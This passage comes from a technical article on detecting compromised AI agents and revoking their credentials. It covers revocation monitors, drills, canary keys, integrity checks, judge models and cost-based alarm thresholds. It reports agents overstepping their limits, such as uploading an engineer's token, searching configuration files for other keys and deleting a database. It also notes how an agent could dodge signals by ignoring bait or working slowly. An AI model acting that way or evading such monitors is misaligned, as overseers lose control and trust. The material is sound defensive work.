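Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that applies their definition. Before a revocation, the operator registers the gateways, the expected calls and the observation period, and nobody can change them afterwards. The monitor then combines the gateways' receipts with records from the tools. It doesn't independently check the issuer's or sender's records for C0 to C2.

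The researchers compared the monitor with two simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Under the first rule, storage at the receiver was enough (C3), so all eight cases counted as complete and seven results were wrong. The second rule required a receipt from every gateway (C4) and gave five wrong results. In one of those cases the observation period was still open, in another the tools' records were missing, and in three the records showed a violation. The monitor, using the full definition, made no errors.

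They made this comparison afterwards, using cases they had written to test their own monitor, so the counts show which mistakes are possible but not how often a company would make them. At the invoice company, for example, a gateway could let a payment through at 14:02, receive the delayed event at 14:05 and then issue a valid receipt. The payment would already have gone out, and in the monitor a late receipt doesn't erase an earlier violation.

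The monitor adds little delay to the decision. With 1,024 gateways, 95% of its assessments took no more than about 7.5 milliseconds, but storing all the receipts took 3.8 seconds. Storing records of 10,000 calls took about ten seconds. A company with many gateways would want to write these records in batches.

### Recovering an event that never reached a gateway

In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a receiver collected its revocation event by polling, and its gateway then refused all 225 calls. But polling can't recover a missed event if the receiver has already acknowledged it through push delivery, because the sender no longer has it queued. The company's software should therefore resend the event when a gateway's receipt is missing, or let gateways read revocations from a separate log.

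The researchers compared ten delivery methods in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. One method combined push delivery with repair by neighbouring gateways and a readable log. When the simulation suppressed 20% of deliveries, this method let through an average of 0.877 calls per gateway after revocation, while polling a log let through 50.549. Repair used 8.001 messages per gateway, just below the researchers' preset cap of 8.1.

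At 50% suppression, repair let through 1.663 calls but used 9.501 messages, so it failed the test of message use. Log polling still used 6.001 messages and let through 50.549 calls. A company that handles payments might accept 3.5 extra messages per gateway to prevent about 49 unauthorised calls. Still, the result suggests that repair needs more messages as faults spread. It comes from simplified models, so a company would need to measure message use on its own system.

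### A revocation drill

The company can run the experiment regularly to test its own system, using a test agent so that the invoice agent can keep working.

1. **List every path to a tool.** The list should include each gateway's own address, direct connections such as the AWS storage bucket, and outside services such as the supplier portal. If someone leaves a gateway off the list, it can stay open without affecting the result.
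2. **Check that the test agent works.** It needs its own name and the same kinds of credentials as the invoice agent. The operator sends a harmless call along each path, such as adding a numbered line to a test ledger. If the call fails before the revocation, a refusal afterwards proves nothing.
3. **Set a deadline and an observation period.** For example, the company might require every path to close within ten seconds and then watch for 20 minutes. Calls made before the deadline measure the delay, and later ones determine the verdict.
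4. **Revoke the test agent's access.** The operator uses the real cut-off procedure and records when each system confirms it. The machines' clocks must agree; Liu and colleagues allowed a difference of at most ten milliseconds.
5. **Keep calling.** A test program sends two numbered calls a second along each path. It should also try the agent's old tokens and resumed connections.
6. **Check the tools' records.** If the ledger contains a line from a call sent after the deadline, the revocation failed on that path, whatever the gateway's log shows.
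7. **Break one path and repeat.** An engineer blocks traffic between one receiver and its gateways and leaves everything else running. Calls should get through unless those gateways fail closed. The purpose is to see whether the company's software reports the missing receipts or wrongly declares the revocation complete.
8. **Restore the path and test again.** The gateways should catch up and refuse every call. New call numbers prevent confusion with lines written during the broken round.

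A few refusals don't prove that a path is closed if several servers share one address. If a fraction *f* of calls would still succeed, the chance that *n* calls in a row all fail is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 5% would still succeed, ten test calls have a 60% chance of all failing. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 consecutive refusals, or about 30 seconds at two calls a second.

The formula assumes that each call reaches a server at random, which may not be true. When Leon deleted one key and then sent requests from three regions, 82% of those from the eastern United States succeeded in the first minute, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. The company should test from every region where its agents run and, if possible, call each gateway directly.

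The test agent should also have its own cloud project. Google's usage graph labeled all requests made with deleted keys "unknown", so an engineer couldn't tell the test agent's failed calls from those of an old program still using another deleted key.

### Reading the result

The four verdicts follow those of Liu and colleagues' monitor, with the deadline added.

| Verdict | Evidence | What the operator does next |
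|---|---|---|
| Complete | The issuer recorded the revocation, every gateway sent a receipt, the observation period has ended, and the records show that no call got through after the deadline | Records the delay on the slowest path |
| Partial | No call is known to have got through after the deadline, but at least one gateway has sent no receipt | Blocks the agent directly at that gateway and resends the event |
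| Unknown | Every gateway sent a receipt, but the observation period is still open or some call or tool records are missing | Treats the agent as still active until the evidence is in |
| Failed | A gateway allowed a call after the deadline, or a tool carried one out | Closes the path and looks for effects to reverse |

The whole test fails if any one path fails. Suppose every gateway stops the test agent within three seconds, but the AWS bucket accepts its calls for 95 seconds, missing the ten-second deadline. The company can set a longer deadline for the bucket only if it is willing to allow up to 190 more reads at two calls a second. Otherwise it should route those reads through a gateway.

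The supplier portal might refuse every test call but give the company no receipt and no access to its records, which would leave the result unknown. Zhu and Wang would not certify a service that offers no reliable way to query it, block an action or confirm that work has ended. In their design, a timeout never counts as success. Refused calls are evidence about the portal's login, but they don't show whether the portal has finished work it accepted earlier.

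Work in transit can also make a revocation look complete too soon. Zhu and Wang describe one service that reports an empty outgoing queue just before sending a message, and another that reports an empty incoming queue just before accepting it. Both reports are correct, but the message can still have an effect. The invoice company should match every payment order that left one system with an order that the next system completed or cancelled. It can't do this for orders waiting for the evening bank run until the run is over, so a 20-minute observation period is too short for those orders.

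Drill results also help in a real incident, when the operator may have no safe way to keep testing the suspect agent's credentials. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of a Google API key to take effect, which adds a margin to the longest delay in the trials. The invoice company can likewise add a margin to the delay on its own slowest revocation path. Until that time has passed, someone should keep checking the tools' records for new actions by the agent, even if every system has reported that the revocation succeeded.

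## Choosing the signals that can trigger revocation

Unlike a drill, which starts on the operator's order, a real incident starts with a sign that something is wrong. These signs differ in what they prove. A key on a public web page is unsafe whatever the agent has done. A failed integrity check shows that the agent's software no longer matches the approved version. A burst of payments may mean only that the agent has a backlog.

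The table lists the main signals, with rough delays for the invoice company.

| Signal | Source | Delay | Usual innocent cause | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential found in public | scanner that searches public code | short after publication, if the scanner covers the site | someone published it by mistake | it can publish the credential but can't undo the discovery |
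| Credential used from an unexpected place | gateway's connection log | immediate | the agent moved to another machine | a hijacked agent on its usual machine never triggers it |
| Planted false credential used | gateway or decoy service | under a second after use | the agent was looking for a way around an error | yes, by leaving the bait alone |
| Failed integrity check | report from the agent's host | until the next check | an update that nobody registered | whoever controls the host can falsify the report |
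| Unusual volume or order of calls | gateway and tool logs | seconds to hours | month-end work | yes, by working slowly |
| A model's judgement that actions don't fit the task | second AI model that reads the calls | one model response | vague instructions | yes, if the second model reads the agent's own explanations |
| Repeated policy denials | gateway's log | immediate once the count is reached | a missing permission | yes, by choosing what to attempt |
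| Risk event from another system | stream of shared signals | seconds to 15 minutes | a false alarm elsewhere | rarely |

### Credentials in the wrong hands

Issuers already revoke leaked keys automatically. GitHub, a code-hosting site, searches public repositories and packages for credentials published by accident. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* describes the process for other companies' tokens.

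1. The issuer gives GitHub a pattern that matches its tokens and as little else as possible.
2. GitHub finds a match in public code, or in a public comment or wiki page.
3. GitHub sends the issuer a signed message containing the token, its type and, usually, the address where it appeared.
4. The issuer checks the signature, revokes the token and notifies its owner.

The issuer decides how to respond to a reported secret, but GitHub recommends treating every one as public and compromised. Buildkite, a company that runs automated software builds, revokes reported tokens automatically. GitHub revokes its own valid tokens when someone pushes them to a public repository, and its *Token expiration and revocation* warns that nobody can restore them. GitLab immediately revokes its own leaked personal access tokens, according to its *Automatic response to leaked secrets*.

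This signal is strong because the issuer can check its own records to see whether the token is real. GitHub also suggests building a 32-bit checksum into each token, which a random string would match only about once in 4.3 billion tries. A key that a developer pasted by mistake is as exposed as a stolen one, so the case for revoking it is just as strong. The documentation gives no error rate, so the case for automatic action rests on this reasoning and on the issuers' established practice.

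A leaked key doesn't prove that the agent is compromised. If a developer published the key, the agent can have a new one immediately, but if the agent published it, it could leak the new one too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites a case from the company's incident log in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A scanner that checks only public code would have missed that. In private repositories with scanning turned on, GitHub alerts the administrators and the person who committed the code, and they must then act.

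The gateway can also report each certificate-bound token that arrives with the wrong certificate, which may mean that someone other than the agent is using the token. But the agent's own renewals can cause the same mismatch, up to 576 times a day if it renews every two and a half minutes. The gateway should check whether the other certificate belongs to the same agent before it raises an alarm.

### Planting a false credential

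A canary is a false credential that no legitimate program needs. The defender plants it where an intruder is likely to look and treats any use of it as an alarm. In *Optional Traps* (2026), the independent researcher Ghifiardi tested whether this works when the intruder is an AI agent. The test used an invented records service whose debug page leaked a real key, and an agent that found the key could export the records.

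The first study placed decoys beside the leak, including a backup file with a canary key. In one session with fixed decoys and one with adaptive decoys, the agent ignored them all, read the real key and exported the records in six calls. It had no reason to explore once it had a key that worked. This shows that decoys can fail to catch an agent, but two sessions are too few to estimate how often.

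For the second study, Ghifiardi changed what the debug page returned and ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Debug page returned | Successful exports | Sessions in which the gateway revoked the agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | a "not found" error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with a canary | a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

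Removing the leak accounted for all the measured prevention. In all 20 matched pairs, the agent succeeded without protection and failed with it. If protection made no difference, the chance of 20 differing pairs all favouring the same condition would be 2 × (1/2)^20, or about 0.000002. The two protected conditions had the same outcome in every pair, so the canary added no measured prevention. It did identify the intruder and let the gateway cut off the intruder's access. In the one session without a revocation, the agent tried a key the service didn't recognise and never used the canary.

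The third study measured revocation speed on Google Cloud. A client with a valid token logged in to OpenCanary, an open-source decoy service. The gateway revoked the client's access 13 milliseconds after the decoy logged the login, and the first refused export followed 76 milliseconds later. The refusal came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, a figure that includes the test program's own delays. A separate legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds, and these two runs are the only timings.

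A canary can't trigger revocation until an agent uses it. In one engagement of the fourth study, five agents attacked the service together. The gateway revoked access for three of them when they first used the canary, which was 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service had offered it. An agent working at the invoice agent's rate could make 78 to 118 calls in that time. The gateway refused the three agents' 58 later requests, while the other two agents kept their access. The attackers exported nothing, but this is poor evidence for the defence because all 90 export requests in that engagement went to an address that didn't exist.

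In another engagement, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched the debug page. It used the key it found there instead and lost its access. A legitimate agent in a later engagement saw the bait and left it alone.

These studies used one invented service and models of 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on the researcher's own machine. The second study also told the agent where to look. Zero exports in 20 sessions is still consistent with a true rate of up to 16.1%. A larger model might recognise the canary, or be less likely to prefer it to its own key.

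But larger agents also make this mistake. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys, much as the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the database. An agent stuck on an error may look in the same places as an intruder, so a canary there can catch both.

One way to distinguish a credential leak from legitimate use is to keep real keys out of the text the model reads. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the model is given only canaries, which are fake credentials used to detect leaks. The agent can do its work without handling any key, so a canary in its output is a sign of a leak. The prototype doesn't cover credentials passed in the structured arguments of a tool call, which is how an agent would usually try to use one.

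### False tools and lists of approved values

The same idea extends to tools. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) gave agents three fake tools, including one whose name openly described sending data to an attacker's server. They also planted five false credentials and checked the values in each call against an approved list, so that a bank transfer could go only to a known account.

In the paper's tests, the agents read data that contained hidden instructions. The traps caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini followed and all 125 that GPT-5-mini followed. The paper reports no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in a similar set of runs, so the 125 probably include attempts that failed. The traps raised no false alarms in 485 runs of harmless tasks on GPT-4o-mini. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.79%, or about eight a day for an agent that processes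 1,000 invoices daily.

With GPT-4o-mini, the approved list fired 120 times and the fake tools fired 15 times. The false credentials never fired in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to open the files that held them. The invoice company could get much of the benefit by checking each payment against its supplier list. A payment to a new supplier, or to one that has changed banks, would then set off a false alarm until a clerk updated the list.

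### Checking the agent's model, tools and instructions

An integrity check compares the agent's current software with an approved version. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the check covered the model, one tool's code and a hash of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Without the check, an attack that swapped the model succeeded in every trial because the substitute behaved normally. An attack that rewrote the prompt succeeded in 73% of trials. With the check, both attacks failed in every trial.

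A mismatch is good evidence of a change, but the change may be an update that someone forgot to register. The company should make registering the new version part of every release. Otherwise, any update could cut off the company's own agents.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. The simulated check ran once, when a request arrived, so it would miss a later change. If the invoice company checked every five minutes, a substitute model could make up to 600 calls before the next check. The agent's host also produces the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify it. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice still has its approved model, tools and prompt, so it passes the check. That attack failed in 52% of trials with or without the check.

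### Unusual volume and order of calls

A fixed limit on request rate is simple to write but hard to set correctly. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a monitor that flags any caller making 60 or more requests a minute. The paper's test program sent about 250 a second, so the monitor flagged harmless requests too. At 120 calls a minute, the invoice agent would trigger this rule constantly, while the median agent in the Harvard logs would stay far below the limit.

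Comparing an agent with its peers or its own history works better. Valente and Zalewski give the example of a person who opens 500% more files than colleagues do. They run this analysis in the slower part of their system, which acts after the access, because it needs data from many events. Signals from the user's device also need processing first and are mostly useful after the access.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a change too small for a simple limit. It keeps a running total *S* of how far each count *x* exceeds an allowance *k*:

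*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(before) + *x* − *k*)

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen limit. Suppose the invoice agent normally pays about two new suppliers an hour, the allowance is 3 and the limit is 5. If it pays four, five and five new suppliers in successive hours, *S* rises to 1, then 3, then 5, which triggers the alarm in the third hour. A rule that triggers only at six new suppliers in one hour would not have raised an alarm.

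*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies the method to how surprising an agent's measurements are, and requires no labelled examples of failure. But it detects malfunctions, and a malfunctioning agent may need repair rather than revocation.

The order of calls can also signal risk. An agent that reads an invoice, changes the supplier's bank details and then pays has made three permitted calls in a worrying order. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models are poor at spotting such sequences, and proposes a monitor trained on normal and deliberately altered runs that stops the agent before its next step. False alarms are a serious problem for all signals of this kind. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which rule-based monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless ones.

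### Asking a model whether an action fits the task

A second AI model can check each call before it runs, as in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. Auto mode doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project. For other actions, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no result, and a slower step re-examines any action the filter flags.

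The judging model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the judging model, and removes the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

In Anthropic's own tests on 10,000 harmless calls, the quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second step cut this to 0.4% but increased misses. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

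The system did much worse in an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate of up to 81% from that test, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Many of those actions were probably out of scope because edits inside the project are exempt. The invoice agent would also be hard to judge, because it works from standing instructions, with no user messages to show what someone wants at that moment.

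Published error rates for these monitors are hard to compare, because each study counts false alarms differently.

| Monitor | Harmful behaviour caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's full system, tested by Anthropic | 83% of 52 real actions; 94.3% of 1,000 invented ones | 0.4% of calls |
| Traps and approved values, tested by Rassul and Rashid | 90.7% to 100% of attacks that two commercial models followed | 0 of 485 tasks |
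| MELON, which repeats the agent's work with key data hidden, cited by Rassul and Rashid | most attacks | 9.28% |
| Rule-based monitors on recorded runs, cited by *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* | most attacks | 29.3% of harmless runs |

A monitor's false-alarm rate looks much lower per call than per run. If false alarms are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.4% of calls will flag at least one call in about 18% of 50-call runs, since 1 − 0.996^50 is 0.18. On the invoice agent, this monitor would raise a false alarm every 250 calls on average, or about every two minutes.

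If each of those alarms revoked the agent's credentials, the agent would be useless. Anthropic makes the alarms tolerable by denying only the flagged call and letting the agent try another way. Without other supporting evidence, a model's judgement is therefore better suited to blocking one payment than to revoking the agent's credentials.

### Counting denied calls

A single denied action is weak evidence of risk. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports one customer team's analysis, in which about 10% of sessions included a denial. Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody has attacked them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this overeager behaviour and tests for it on harmless tasks. Denials are sometimes wrong. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that the same action may be acceptable or forbidden depending on who authorised it, and that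 users tired of false denials may turn the safeguard off.

Repeated denials look more suspicious, but they can have innocent causes too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and a gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent accounted for all five, and the gate denied one of its attempts seven times. No agent followed the malicious instructions that the researchers had planted, so an attacker didn't cause the retries.

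Auto mode stops an agent after three consecutive denials or 20 in total and asks a person what to do. If nobody is available, it ends the process. The limit of 20 suits a coding session but not an agent that runs all day. At a false-denial rate of 0.4%, the invoice agent would reach that limit after about 5,000 calls, or 42 minutes. The company should count denials over a short period and count retries of the same call once. It should also record what the gateway refused, because 20 attempts to read a missing file are less worrying than two attempts to change a supplier's bank account.

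### Warnings from other systems

An outside warning may concern a person rather than the agent. In Valente and Zalewski's example, the user who prompted an agent has recently tried to open data unrelated to their work, and this counts against the agent's next request. Similarly, if a warning says that someone has hijacked the account of the finance clerk who authorised an invoice agent, it is relevant to the agent too, although it could be a false alarm caused by the clerk logging in from a hotel.

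The company should find out what each sender bases its warnings on. If the authorization server and the email service both report high risk, they may have reacted to the same failed login. Counting that login twice would distort any score the company builds from its signals. The txn field in a shared-signals event helps identify such duplicates.

### Protecting the path from the sensor to the gateway

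If a signal automatically triggers credential revocation, anyone who can fake that signal can shut down healthy agents. Ghifiardi's cloud test included several defences against this.

1. A small program called an adapter accepts decoy alerts only from the decoy's verified network address.
2. The adapter removes sensitive details, such as the password that the intruder typed.
3. It adds an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret that only the adapter and the gateway share. Changing the message makes the code wrong.
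4. The gateway recomputes the code. It rejects an event with a wrong code, one more than 30 seconds old, or one that it has already received.
5. The gateway blocks the client at the network address from which its connection comes, and ignores any address that the client merely claims in a request header.

The adapter refused a forged alert from the attacking client. The gateway refused both an event with an invalid code and a copy of a genuine event. After the revocation, the attacker claimed a different address and still got no access.

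Network addresses are poor identifiers outside a lab because several agents may share one. Ghifiardi gave each agent a signed identity in the later tests, and revoking one agent didn't affect the others. The invoice company can identify each agent by the name in its certificate. The lab gateway kept its revocations and event history only in memory, so a restart would have erased both. A production gateway needs to save them to disk.

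Replay protection matters most when the company can lift a block. GitHub signs its leak notices with a key that issuers can verify, but its sample notice has no timestamp. This does little harm because revoking a token twice has the same effect as revoking it once. But an attacker could resend an old order to suspend the invoice agent each time a clerk cleared the agent.

An unauthenticated sender can safely trigger revocation if they have to present the credential itself. For example, GitHub lets anyone revoke a GitHub token by submitting it, without logging in. If someone who shouldn't have the token can submit it, it has leaked. A revocation request that names only the agent needs an authenticated sender, because names aren't secret.

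The 30-second limit means that an attacker who can delay alerts by 31 seconds can make the gateway discard all of them. The adapter should resend each alert with a new timestamp until the gateway confirms it, and send regular test messages so that the gateway can detect when messages stop arriving. The monitoring system also needs protection. During the multi-agent tests, Ghifiardi found and had to fix a flaw that let a specially written address make the monitoring hub contact other internal machines.

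Signatures can't stop an attacker from provoking a genuine alarm. Someone could email the company an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to try a key from the debug page. If the agent obeys, the canary fires, every signature is valid, and the company loses its invoice agent. Blocking the agent is still reasonable, because it has followed a stranger's instructions. But a replacement with new credentials would read the same invoice and do the same. The alert should therefore record what the agent read just before it used the canary, so that someone can remove the invoice before the agent restarts.

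## Setting the threshold that triggers action

A trigger is the rule that turns signals into an alert, a suspension or a revocation. A hard rule acts on a single event, such as the use of a canary key. A scoring rule adds up weaker signals and acts when the total crosses a threshold. The choice between them depends on the probability that the agent is compromised given the event, which is usually much lower than the detector's accuracy suggests.

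### Why most alarms are false

Take an invented example in which 1 in 10,000 of the invoice agent's sessions is compromised, and a detector flags 95% of the compromised sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 compromised ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.94% of the flagged sessions would be compromised, which means about 105 false alarms for each true alarm.

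The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate (the share of all sessions that are compromised), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

P(compromised, given an alarm) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

People who estimate this probability by intuition tend to leave out *b*, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out the consequences for computer security, using the example of a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At that rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have 58% true alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, about 2%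 of alarms would be true, even with perfect detection. A company choosing a detector for automatic revocation should therefore look at the false-alarm rate first.

Detectors built for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined one with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a random attacked run above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs were attacked, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacked, 0.4% of its alerts would be true. The mix of harmless runs mattered as much as the attack rate, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. A test on the invoice company's quiet mid-month sessions would probably make a detector look better than it is at month end.

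Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. *StepShield* (2026) reports that about 60% of one detector's alerts are true "even at realistic base rates", but 8.1% of the runs in the test set were rogue. A company with that rate in production would have to take the agent out of service. The detector caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, so if 1 in 10,000 runs were rogue, 0.17% of its alerts would be true.

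When an alarm ends the whole run, the threshold has to be set by the false-alarm rate per run, which can be much higher than the rate per call. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector set to flag 5% of calls flagged at least one call in 59% of runs. The figure would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent, but they clustered in the same runs. That threshold may be manageable if flagged calls are only reviewed, but not if each flag stops the run.

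### Weighing a mistaken action against the loss it prevents

A low probability of compromise can still justify action if the possible loss is large enough. Let *p* be the probability that the session is compromised, *C* the cost of acting against a harmless session, and *L* the loss that action prevents in a compromised one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is cheaper when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

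*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Ling and Sheng give the same derivation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) and credit the theory largely to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

Suppose a mistaken revocation costs the invoice company $500 in delayed payments and staff time, and a correct one prevents a loss of $50,000. The threshold is 500/50,500, or 0.99%. A flagged session has a 0.94% chance of being compromised, so it falls just below the threshold. If a suspension costs $50 and prevents the same loss, the threshold drops to 0.1% and the session is well above it. The table shows the results of applying each action to every alarm in a million sessions, again with invented figures.

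| Action on every alarm | Threshold | Cost of 9,999 mistakes | Loss prevented in 95 compromised sessions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation at $500 | 0.99% | $4,999,500 | $4,750,000 | loses $249,500 |
| Suspension at $50 that prevents the whole loss | 0.10% | $499,950 | $4,750,000 | saves $4,250,050 |
| Suspension at $50 that prevents a tenth of it | 0.99% | $499,950 | $475,000 | loses $24,950 |

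The last row shows why *L* must be the loss that the action prevents. A suspension that reaches the payment tool after the evening bank run may prevent very little loss, even if the fraud is large.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In a well-known set of loan data, the cost table listed a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way. The invoice company could make a similar mistake. Stopping its agent for a day loses the company $20,000, whether or not the agent was compromised. Suppose stopping a compromised agent prevents a theft of $50,000. The net gain is $30,000, so the threshold is 20,000/(20,000 + 30,000), or 40%. Forgetting to subtract the cost of the stoppage would give 20,000/(20,000 + 50,000), or 29%, and the company would stop the agent too readily.

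The costs can also vary between events. Elkan notes that a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If it costs $10 to hold a payment for a clerk to check, the threshold is about 2% for a $500 payment and 0.02% for a $50,000 payment. The gateway can calculate the threshold for each payment.

Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the base rate has the same effect on the decision as doubling the loss, but a company with few past incidents can only guess the base rate. If 2 in 10,000 sessions were compromised, the probability that a flagged session is compromised would rise to 1.9%, which would justify revocation. A session that misses the threshold by 0.05 percentage points is therefore a borderline case, and the company should prefer an action that would still be sensible if its guess were wrong by a factor of two or more.

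### When one event is enough

Bayes' theorem is simpler in odds. The odds of compromise after an event are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, which is how many times as often the event occurs in compromised sessions as in harmless ones. The invented detector's ratio is 95. An alarm with a ratio of 1 carries no information, and some products come close to 1. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's mcp-scanner on sessions with tampered tools. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of those in which none did.

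In this form, the cost rule is to act when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − *b*)/*b* × *C*/*L*. This threshold is 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, for the $500 revocation and about 10 for the $50 suspension. An event with a ratio far above 100 can trigger revocation by itself.

Such an event can be a useful trigger even if it misses many attacks. Suppose half of all hijacked agents use a canary key, and one harmless session in a million does. The likelihood ratio is 500,000, and about 98% of the sessions that use the key are compromised. The company needs other triggers to catch the other half of hijacked agents, but it can safely act on this one without waiting.

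Hard rules also suit actions that are too damaging to wait for a second sign. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in one call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets outside the company, which the classifier is designed never to approve. Organisations can add their own hard denies, which work alongside auto mode's limits on repeated denials. A hard deny refuses only one action, so it needs less evidence than a revocation.

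Requiring two detectors to agree is a compromise between a hard rule and a score. If two detectors each had the invented rates and erred independently, both would flag 90.25% of compromised sessions and only 0.01% of harmless ones. The probability of compromise after a double alarm would be 47%, compared with 0.94% after a single one. *Pre-Crime for Agents* proposes halting an agent only when a probe of the model and a second detector flag the same call. Real detectors often flag the same unusual but harmless behavior, so the improvement is smaller than calculated, and the company has to measure it on its own sessions.

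### Letting weaker signs add up

Most signals have likelihood ratios far below 100, but the product of several may exceed 100. This product can serve as a running score, updated as the session proceeds. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method of this kind that monitors for runs likely to fail.

1. After each step, a second model, the verifier, gives the run so far a score.
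2. The monitor calculates how much more likely the whole sequence of scores is in an unsuccessful run than in a successful one. This ratio is *M*.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α, where α is the share of successful runs that the operator is willing to interrupt by mistake.

With a threshold of 100, a successful run has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however many steps it takes. This prevents the false alarm rate from growing over a session, as it can when the rate is set per call. The exact guarantee requires knowing how the scores are distributed in successful and unsuccessful runs. An operator who estimates these distributions from a limited sample gets a weaker guarantee.

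The same arithmetic would work for compromise. Suppose the invoice agent changes suppliers' bank details several times, and each change is four times as likely in a compromised session as in a harmless one. After two changes *M* is 16, which passes the suspension threshold of 10. After four it is 256, which passes the revocation threshold of 100. Ordinary calls have ratios slightly below 1 and gradually lower *M*. Multiplying is valid only if each sign adds new information, so four changes from one supplier's corrected address list should count once.

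The company may need to correct a detector's reported probability before using it in this calculation. Developers often train detectors on data in which half the runs are attacks. A reported probability of 99% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the corrected probability is 0.98%. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction. The formula assumes that only the base rate differs between the training data and real use, and that compromised sessions look the same in both, as do harmless ones.

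Averaging unrelated measurements can hide a problem. A change that affected only the model's uncertainty, for example, would be hidden by averaging it with dozens of normal measurements. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* therefore keeps separate cumulative sums, as described earlier, for the content of an agent's output, the model's uncertainty and the details of the agent's actions, and bases the alarm on the highest of the three.

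A low trust score stops an agent only once services refuse its credentials. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* simulated an agent that suddenly sped up and had its credentials revoked when its trust score fell below 0.4. The agent completed about 16 unauthorised operations when each credential was limited to 100 operations, and about 2,951 when services accepted a long-lived credential until it expired. Adjusting the threshold would have made little difference in the second case.

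### AgentCap's trust score

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) shows how a simple score can control an agent's permissions. The design places a gate between the agent and its tools. Each approved call gets a short-lived signed token for one action on one resource. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

The gate keeps a trust score *t* between 0 and 1 for each agent, which starts at 0.8.

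- After a normal outcome, *t* becomes *t* + *r*(1 − *t*), with *r* = 0.01. The score regains 1% of its distance from 1.
- After an anomaly, *t* becomes *t*(1 − *d*), with *d* = 0.3. The score loses 30% of its value.

An anomaly is a call that the gate denies or a completed call that the company's own software labels anomalous. Three in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. With the default settings, the agent loses write access after the second anomaly. After the third, the gate revokes all the agent's tokens and sandboxes it, which means the gate refuses to issue it new ones. The banking policy sets the limit for this last step at 0.3. The paper gives no default for the write-access limit, but the stated behaviour implies a value above 0.392 and no higher than 0.560.

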